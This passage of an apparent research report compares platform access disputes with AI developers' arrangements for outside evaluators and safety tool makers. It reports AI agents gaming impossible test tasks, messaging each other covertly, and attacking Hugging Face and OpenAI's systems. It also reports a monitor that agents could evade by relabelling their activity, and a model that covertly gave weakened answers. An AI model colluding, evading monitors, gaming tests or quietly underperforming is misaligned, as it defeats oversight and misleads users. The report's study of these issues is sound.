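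On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its APIs, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). The company accused them of building the extension to evade its detection systems and of scraping (automatically copying) data that included usernames. It also linked the ban to its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

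The FTC rejected that excuse two days later. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the agreement allowed exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". He hoped that Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". By then, a Facebook spokesman had conceded that the agreement did not require the ban, according to *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research*. The next day, members of the U.S. Senate (2021) asked in a letter what evidence Facebook had that the research exposed anyone who had not consented, but Facebook kept the ban.

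Facebook had reason to be careful about outsiders collecting data, because in the Cambridge Analytica scandal an academic's app had harvested millions of users' details for a political consultancy. But the NYU volunteers had chosen to install the extension, and Facebook could have written an exception for such research. Its false claim about the FTC makes the rest of its explanation harder to trust.

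Facebook's parent company, Meta, later closed a research tool of its own, CrowdTangle, which Facebook had bought in 2016. The tool showed which public posts were spreading fastest on Meta's platforms, and journalists used it to publish lists of popular posts that sometimes embarrassed the company. Meta closed it on August 14, 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election, and said its newer Content Library provided more complete data. More than 100 organizations had signed an open letter, led by Mozilla, asking Meta to wait until January 2025, and the European Commission had opened an investigation that covered the closure. Meta added some public dashboards for the European elections in June but otherwise kept to its schedule.

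The Content Library offered some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but researchers had to apply for access, and most commercial news organizations did not qualify. Fewer people could use it, and those who could were less likely to publish findings that embarrassed Meta quickly.

Academics had studied Twitter, now called X, for years through free interfaces. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, it ended most free access and began charging $42,000 a month or more for data on the scale that many studies needed. Musk blamed abuse by bots and scammers. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how the nonprofit gathered data for its reports about hate speech on the site. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 and concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. European law now gives some researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, and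 in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

X also had a commercial motive, because it sells data and AI developers had become eager to buy it. The lawsuit is stronger evidence of hostility to critics than the prices are, because the prices applied to everyone.

### The cases compared

| Case | Restriction | Stated reason | Owner's competing product | Who pushed back | Time and outcome |
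|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Vista, 2005–2008 | No changes to the running kernel | Security, stability | OneCare | Symantec, McAfee, European Commission | Restriction stayed; new interfaces 17 months after Microsoft promised them |
| Windows after CrowdStrike, 2024–2026 | Plan to move security products out of the kernel | Stability | Defender | Security companies and regulators, before any ban | New interfaces after 28 months, designed with large vendors |
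| Apple, 2018–2021 | Removal of parental-control apps using MDM | Children's privacy | Screen Time | App makers, parents, press, regulators | Apps allowed back in June 2019; interface in 2021 |
| NYU Ad Observatory, 2021 | Account bans, loss of API access | Users' privacy | None | FTC, senators, researchers' lawyers | Facebook dropped its legal argument within days but kept the ban |
| CrowdTangle, 2024 | Closure of the tool | Better replacement | None | Researchers, Mozilla, European Commission | Closed on schedule, five months after the announcement |
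| X, from 2023 | End of most free access; lawsuit | Abuse of free access | None, but X sells the data | Researchers, European Commission | Lawsuit failed in eight months; EU fine in 2025; most free access did not return |

The companies with products to sell did better than the researchers. Symantec, McAfee and the parental-control apps all competed with the platform owners' own products, and all eventually got a supported interface. None of the three research groups got its old access back. If fear of competition were the main reason platform owners shut outsiders out, the researchers should have had an easier time than the companies. Their treatment fits a worry about what outsiders will publish.

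Another possible explanation, besides the owners' motives, is that the researchers lost because they had less power than software companies. This could be true even if Facebook feared them no more than Apple feared OurPact. Software companies have customers who complain when a product stops working, money for lawyers, and a competition regulator whose job includes hearing from them. The FTC could correct Facebook's account of a privacy agreement, but Levine wrote that settling disputes between Facebook and outsiders was not the agency's role.

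All of the stated reasons had some truth to them, so whether a danger exists is a poor test for pretext. Better tests are whether the owner's own product follows the same rule and whether a milder rule would have worked. Microsoft did well on the first test in 2006 and less well on the second. Apple did badly on both, because Screen Time could use functions that Apple denied to outsiders, and a milder rule requiring a promise about data turned out to be enough.

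These cases suggest that makers of safety tools can expect delays and a weaker position than the AI developer's own product, but probably won't be excluded permanently if they have large customers or a regulator on their side. Uninvited researchers have less reason for optimism. The cases provide little evidence about independent evaluators, since none of the outsiders was testing the platform at its owner's invitation. The dozen companies that helped Microsoft redesign access to Windows come closest, and they were involved partly because their products ran on so many of its customers' computers.

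These cases can't show how often platform owners shut outsiders out. A ban produces complaints, news stories and sometimes a congressional report, while an interface that works for ten years leaves almost no record. Most of the roughly 100 companies in Microsoft's antivirus programme have never had a public dispute with Microsoft. Even the count of 11 apps out of 17 covers only the most popular apps in one category, at a time when reporters already suspected a purge. Some exclusions may also be missing from the record, because some outsiders who lose access keep quiet for fear of losing more, as Novell said it had done.

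## What access do AI developers give independent evaluators?

At the end of 2025, outside evaluators usually tested a new AI model through an API for a few days or weeks shortly before its release. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to let small teams of evaluators work inside their offices. Both companies kept the right to remove confidential information from what those teams publish.

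### Testing before release

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, compared the outside testing that eight developers allowed. Much of its information came from the developers' own survey answers. The institute gave no testing period for Anthropic, so the table takes that figure from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, where miclchen compiled a list from published documents with the help of an AI model.

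| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups, including METR | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | OpenAI had to approve reports on the unreleased model |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week | Early version, through the API | After company review |
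| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | 3 to 5 weeks | Outputs only, filters off | Google's staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An academy under China's industry ministry | Not given | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Free after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | Not given | Not given | Not given |

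xAI reported the longest period in the table, more than five weeks, but didn't name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them to confirm it. Z.ai reported the most generous terms, with no limit on the number of queries and freedom to publish after release, but its evaluator answers to a government ministry that may want some findings withheld. The blanks for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba mean that the Institute found no mention of outside testing, though some may have taken place.

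OpenAI's entry looks better than most because it named its evaluators and METR published a full report. But the outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had begun using the model widely inside the company. If an evaluator had found that internal use was dangerous, it would have been too late to stop that use from starting.

Testing periods did not get longer in 2026. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. According to miclchen, the UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. Apollo also received early versions of Opus 4.6, but declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. In April, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5,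 including a weekend. Among these companies' recent models, GPT-5 came closest to the EU figure. METR received it four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks.

The list covers only disclosed periods and stops in April 2026. Some tests also need less time than others, since running a fixed set of biology questions is quicker than designing experiments to catch a model deceiving its overseers. Still, three working days is 15% of what the code recommends. The simplest explanation is that developers were in a hurry to release their models. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

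Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make no general promise to give outside evaluators access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that their safety frameworks provide for outside tests where "appropriate" or "feasible", and that the developer decides when that is.

Although evaluators had less time, some got to see more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed risks from AI agents working inside those companies. The pilot included tests of the companies' best internal models, which the public could not use. METR stated that, apart from redactions it had marked, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. For Meta in particular, this was a large change from its blank entry a few months earlier.

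In March 2026 METR also tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. They report that one of the flaws it uncovered was that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By changing a single setting, an agent could relabel its activity and avoid the monitor altogether. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems.

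### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

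METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, study the incident at its offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then for two more when they raised questions about how it had put the data together. After their second draft noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts on a third visit in mid-August. They had six days there in total and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR used roughly $400,000 of free model time.

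The extra visits improved the report. For example, the investigators first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. If they had left after two days, as planned, they might have published that mistake.

OpenAI's restrictions were substantial all the same:

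- The investigation covered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI investigated, or what it planned to change.
- The investigators could not query the main model involved, which they called HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". Nor could they directly examine data from the infrastructure it had used.
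- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms.
- OpenAI allowed the published report to quote thirty passages of raw reasoning. A private version for the company had more than 100, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others.

OpenAI invited its critics back twice and gave them more data each time, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to bury the incident. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. But the agreed questions were about the agents' conduct, and questions about OpenAI's own conduct, the ones most likely to embarrass it, were not allowed. The ban on querying HPIM also harmed the science, because the investigators could read what the model had written during the attack but couldn't run it again under different conditions to check their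 explanation of why it had behaved that way.

METR admitted in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. OpenAI's goodwill mattered to the investigators without OpenAI having to threaten anyone, as Microsoft's did to Novell.

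According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The usual tests, which begin shortly before a release, would therefore have missed it. Apollo Research used the incident to argue that evaluators need to start working inside AI developers' organizations much earlier.

### The promises of September 2026

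Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on September 12. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, and the AI Evaluator Forum also counted a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the calls for embedding.

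The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed, commits its signers to much less than Altman promised. As Anthropic describes the accord's pledge on outside evaluation, a developer could meet it by hiring an auditor to test a finished model through an API.

On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on what would make embedded evaluation credible. Besides the financial independence already described, the letter asks for:

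- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff
- several evaluators with different expertise, who can say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company
- direct contact with the company's board
- protection from lawsuits or loss of funding after unwelcome findings
- redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security

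On the same day, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, which did not fit those terms well. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

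OpenAI published its own principles for assessors a few days later. They give the company time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable for a flaw that hackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company has broken its own safety rules.

### The dispute over publication

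Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) reported that both companies had privately been asking for significant control over publication. Its two main sources, both anonymous and familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The two sides had discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time.

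Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

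Anthropic confirmed part of the story in its reply. A right to approve a new evaluator's report is editorial control, even if temporary, and new evaluators are the least able to refuse such terms.

OpenAI's reply describes a real change from its earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts at the time, which required evaluators to submit their work "for review and approval in writing" before publishing and treated all output from unreleased models as confidential. Under those terms, OpenAI could have blocked a critical report without giving a reason. It has much less power if it can only cut particular details and the evaluator can tell readers about the cuts.

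### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR two days after the Reuters story. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic provided their workspace and equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

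METR published the first results of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors might improve them faster than it can make them safe. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

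Readers of that assessment know METR's conclusion and that important evidence was redacted, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They therefore have to rely on METR's reputation much more than they would with an ordinary scientific paper. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, which makes a second opinion more useful.

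Anthropic has nevertheless let METR disagree with it in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic then gave METR more access. A later, milder review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

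### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. The terms below come from Transluce's announcement and from passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

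| Assessor | Subject | Access | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Versions of the model from during the run, with records of its behaviour | Covers only that run at first; another assessment, of monitoring, may follow |
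| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw reasoning, at least one of them internal-only | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The internal workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work appears to involve white-box access, which no outside evaluator had piloted on a closed model as of January 2026. That is progress, but the evaluator with the most access to the models reports mainly to the company that owns them. Goodfire plans to publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than independent evaluation. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

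Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off an important monitor for a week. Under the rule about employees, Apollo could publish this only if it found proof in the logs or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If it found no proof and OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

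Transluce has published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes that access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publish a list of the requests OpenAI turns down. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

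The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits. HPIM, which led the attack on Hugging Face, was an internal-only model. If Transluce found another internal model behaving the same way, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report. It could not tell the public or Hugging Face. The committee might act on the warning, but Transluce would be relying on OpenAI's own oversight in the kind of case where outsiders most need to know.

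### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

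That last rule is likely to keep some people quiet, because an employee worried about a safety problem may not want the company to know who raised it. Von Arx's comparison with a real employee is fair, since few employees could do their jobs without Slack or being free to ask colleagues questions.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

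Both sides describe the same agreements accurately. The access is deeper than any OpenAI gave evaluators in 2025 but well short of what Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz makes both points. He welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He also observes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its White House Accord commitments without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge, and he worries that the company is quietly retreating to the weaker Accord commitments. Transluce's plan for a broader assessment in early 2027 gives reason to hope otherwise, but the two organizations have not settled the details.

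The agreements are also temporary. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months, because developers keep changing their models and monitors. Of the two chief executives, the researchers credit only Amodei with committing to an ongoing arrangement.

### The other developers

Every embedded assessment described above took place at Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot in early 2026, so both have let an outside evaluator look beyond their released products. Hassabis's support for embedding suggests Google may go further. Musk's support is harder to interpret, because xAI had not even named the evaluators it used in 2025.

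Much less is known about the Chinese developers. Z.ai's reported work with a state academy shows that outside testing takes place in China too, but the information about its terms comes from the company's own survey response. Anyone can download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models and test them without permission. But downloading a model doesn't let an evaluator see how the company monitors its own agents, or test models it hasn't released.

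### Withholding, conditional access or opening up?

The access Anthropic and OpenAI gave independent evaluators by December 2026 is best described as conditional. Evaluators had more access than a year earlier, but the companies kept some control over what the public could learn. Economic reasoning predicted roughly this result.

The same reasoning predicted that developers would set the strictest terms for the models that worry them most. That looks right, since the Hugging Face investigators could not query HPIM and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. But the newest internal models also contain the secrets competitors most want, so a company worried only about those secrets might have imposed the same terms.

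Anthropic let METR publish conclusions that were bad for Anthropic's reputation but redacted evidence that might help its competitors, which suggests that it cared more about trade secrets than embarrassment. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce suggests more concern about embarrassment, because it forbids even a bare statement that an internal model deceived its overseers, which need not reveal any trade secret. OpenAI may have wanted a simple rule that its lawyers could apply without arguing over each sentence, but the rule also protects it from bad publicity.

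Competition between developers seems to have helped, since Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's. But the agreements OpenAI signed two months later were narrower than the promise.

There is little sign that either developer was trying to protect a product, as Microsoft was in 1994. OpenAI gave Apollo's team access to some of its monitoring systems, even though Apollo would be the obvious assessor to exclude because its Watcher overlaps with OpenAI's own monitor.

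## How do AI developers treat safety tool makers and uninvited researchers?

Apollo's Watcher is one of many outside safety products that overlap with something an AI developer makes. A repeat of Microsoft's 1994 treatment of WordPerfect seems most likely in this market, because developers and outsiders can compete for the same customers. So far, though, the AI case most like WordPerfect's involved a coding tool, Windsurf, which lost most of its access to Anthropic's models in 2025. In the safety tool market, the clearest move by a developer was OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, which makes testing software.

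### Filters, monitors and tests

A filter checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that breaks the rules. A monitor watches an AI agent while it works. Testing software attacks an application before its public release so that the owner can fix any flaws it finds. One product can do several of these jobs. Promptfoo began with testing, but it can also turn the flaws it finds into blocking rules for the live application, according to the research firm Sacra.

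A bank with a customer-service chatbot might use Promptfoo like this:

1. The bank's programmers write a file that lists the model behind the chatbot, some test questions and the criteria for a good answer.
2. Promptfoo runs on the bank's own computers and sends the questions to the model through the API, using the bank's account with the AI developer.
3. It scores the replies. It can also generate attacks such as prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read.
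4. The programmers fix what went wrong and run the tests again whenever they change the chatbot.

Promptfoo needs nothing here that an ordinary customer doesn't have. WordPerfect's makers, by contrast, needed instructions that only Microsoft could supply.

AI developers and cloud companies offer safety tools too. OpenAI has a moderation service, Microsoft has Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon has Bedrock Guardrails. Promptfoo can connect to all of them, so an outside tool may work alongside a developer's product as well as compete with it. The developers supply their own tools in quite different ways:

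| Tool | Owner | How customers get it |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, since 2026 | Free and open source |
| ModelAudit, which scans downloaded model files for security flaws | OpenAI, through Promptfoo | Open source |
| Evals, for testing AI applications | OpenAI | Hosted on OpenAI's platform, now closing |
| Codex auto-review | OpenAI | Part of its coding agent |
| Misuse classifiers for Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Built into the service |
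| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for automated monitoring | Anthropic | Announced for business customers |

Anthropic's classifiers are separate AI systems that screen for attempts to misuse Claude, for instance to attack computers or develop biological weapons. They come with the model, as Word came with Office, but they replace few outside products. The bank mostly wants to know whether its chatbot will leak account details, and a classifier that screens for weapons research can't test for that. Codex auto-review, which checks the work of OpenAI's coding agent, comes closer to competing with a product like Watcher.

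### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying Promptfoo and planned to build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. Promptfoo was two years old and had 23 staff. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that it had customers at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms. Investors had valued Promptfoo at $86 million the previous July, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*.

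Promptfoo still works with competitors' models, as its founders promised. After the deal, its public code page continued to offer side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The page also lists Anthropic as a user.

OpenAI then began closing Evals, its own testing product, and in June advised customers to move to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's platform, whereas a Promptfoo test is a file that customers keep with their own code and can use to test another company's model. Customers following OpenAI's guide had to rebuild their tests by hand and check that the new scoring behaved like the old.

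This is almost the reverse of what Microsoft did. OpenAI withdrew something that customers had built on, but it directed them to a replacement that makes it easier to leave OpenAI. The economics of foreclosure suggested that developers would most restrict tools that make leaving easier.

The purchase better fits the prediction that developers would bundle their own safety tools and give those tools better information. OpenAI plans to make automated security testing a native part of Frontier, so a company that runs its agents there will have less reason to pay for a separate tester. The founders also expected access to research "at the model and inference layers", meaning the model itself and the systems that run it. The announcement does not offer that research to other makers of testing software. However, those companies may never have had such access, and OpenAI's plans do not show that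 any of them has lost sales.

OpenAI could also let Promptfoo's support for other models fall behind. Promptfoo's open-source licence gives some protection, because anyone may copy the existing code and keep developing it, a right WordPerfect's makers did not have with the Windows code. But somebody would have to do that work, and the people who know Promptfoo's code best now work for OpenAI.

The deal might help Promptfoo's competitors. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that businesses using models from several developers may suspect Promptfoo of favouring OpenAI and turn to companies such as Protect AI, SPLX or Noma Security. That seems plausible, since buyers of a safety test have reason to care who owns it, but it is an analyst's forecast rather than a measured shift in sales.

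### The customers Anthropic cut off

Windsurf sold an AI coding tool that many people used with Claude. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the decision by saying it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing power.

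This has most of the features of the WordPerfect case. Windsurf had built a product on Anthropic's platform, and Anthropic, which had its own coding product, Claude Code, withdrew access mainly for competitive reasons. But Kaplan gave the competitive reason publicly within days, while Microsoft gave developers a partly false explanation. Anthropic also singled out one customer because of who was expected to buy it, whereas Microsoft withdrew the namespace extensions from everyone. Finally, Windsurf could use other developers' models, while WordPerfect had no substitute for Windows.

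OpenAI never completed the purchase. Windsurf's executives went to Google, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, another maker of coding software. The failed takeover makes it hard to tell how much losing Claude alone hurt Windsurf.

Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI too. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* reported that Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", including by training competing models. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that comparing models was standard industry practice, and that it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return.

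Anthropic announced an exception for "benchmarking and safety evaluations". TechRepublic understood this to mean that OpenAI would keep access for those purposes, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. The announcement alone therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's safety testers could keep using Claude.

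It would also be hard to apply. OpenAI's comparisons reportedly covered coding and creative writing as well as how Claude handled self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. An engineer could use the same results to make a model safer or to make it sell better. If Anthropic decides which comparisons count as safety work, it also decides which competitors are allowed to do safety work.

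Read literally, the ban on competing products could cover safety tool makers. If a company used Claude to judge whether other AI agents were behaving dangerously and sold the result as a monitor, Anthropic could argue that this competes with its own monitoring products. Anthropic didn't argue this in either of the 2025 disputes, and doing so would be strange for a company that wants more safety work done. But a small company would have little power to resist if Anthropic did.

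Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, and Kaplan thought it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. But Promptfoo's users supply their own API keys, so Anthropic sells Claude to them and not to Promptfoo. Anthropic would have to turn away its own customers to shut the tool out. It could more easily cut off a safety tool maker that buys model access itself and resells it as part of a product.

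### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic disclosed a new restriction on people who build AI in the model's system card, a 319-page document about its abilities and safety. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description of measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development". The examples included systems for training large models and the design of AI chips.

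For cybersecurity and biology, Fable openly passed flagged requests to an older, less capable model. Here it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the methods Anthropic named: changing the user's prompt before it reached the model, adjusting the model's internal activity to steer the answer, or applying a small amount of extra training that made the model less useful.

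Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the reaction was furious, and some of it came from AI safety experts who usually supported the company. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Dean Ball called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the work it was hindering elsewhere.

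A day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. According to its revised system card, when a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, an older model now answers and the user gets a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason, but the customer can choose to have an older model answer instead.

The reversal made the restriction visible but left it in place. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post about the system card, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models but made a serious mistake by hiding the limits. Hidden limits can mislead anyone testing the model. Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account gives Fable 100 tasks in building AI training systems, and it completes 30 with hidden limits when it would have completed 60 without them. The researcher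 would report that the model is half as good at speeding up AI development as it really is, and would have no way of spotting the error. If the block were visible, the researcher would at least know to throw those results out. METR had tested the underlying model by invitation, so the hidden limits would probably have misled mainly people without an agreement.

Anthropic's limits somewhat resemble Microsoft's Java tools, but Microsoft misled the developers who relied on those tools. Anthropic disclosed its limits in a public document, though it did not tell the person receiving a weakened answer.

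*Behold Mythos!* compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competitors to its applications, which Microsoft never did to WordPerfect. As written, Anthropic's ban on competing products is much broader than anything Microsoft did to WordPerfect in 1994, but the Fable limits are narrow in practice. They target the construction of frontier models, and Anthropic says they should not affect most AI development and research. A company writing a monitor or a set of tests would seldom need help with the blocked tasks.

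### How close any of this comes to 1994

| Case | Had the company already given access? | What it was protecting | Who lost access or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace extensions, 1994 | Yes | Word and Office | All outside developers, including a direct competitor |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Yes | Claude, from a rival buyer; also scarce computing power | A maker of coding tools |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Claude and Claude Code | A rival developer that also ran safety comparisons |
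| Fable 5 limits, 2026 | No, the limits came with the model | Its lead in AI, or the public, or both | Anyone building frontier models |
| OpenAI Evals, 2026 | Yes | Nothing obvious | Users, who got a more portable replacement |

None of these cases closely matches WordPerfect's in the safety tool market. Windsurf's case resembles WordPerfect's, but Windsurf is a coding tool. The Evals closure did involve an evaluation tool, but OpenAI offered a better alternative than Microsoft did.

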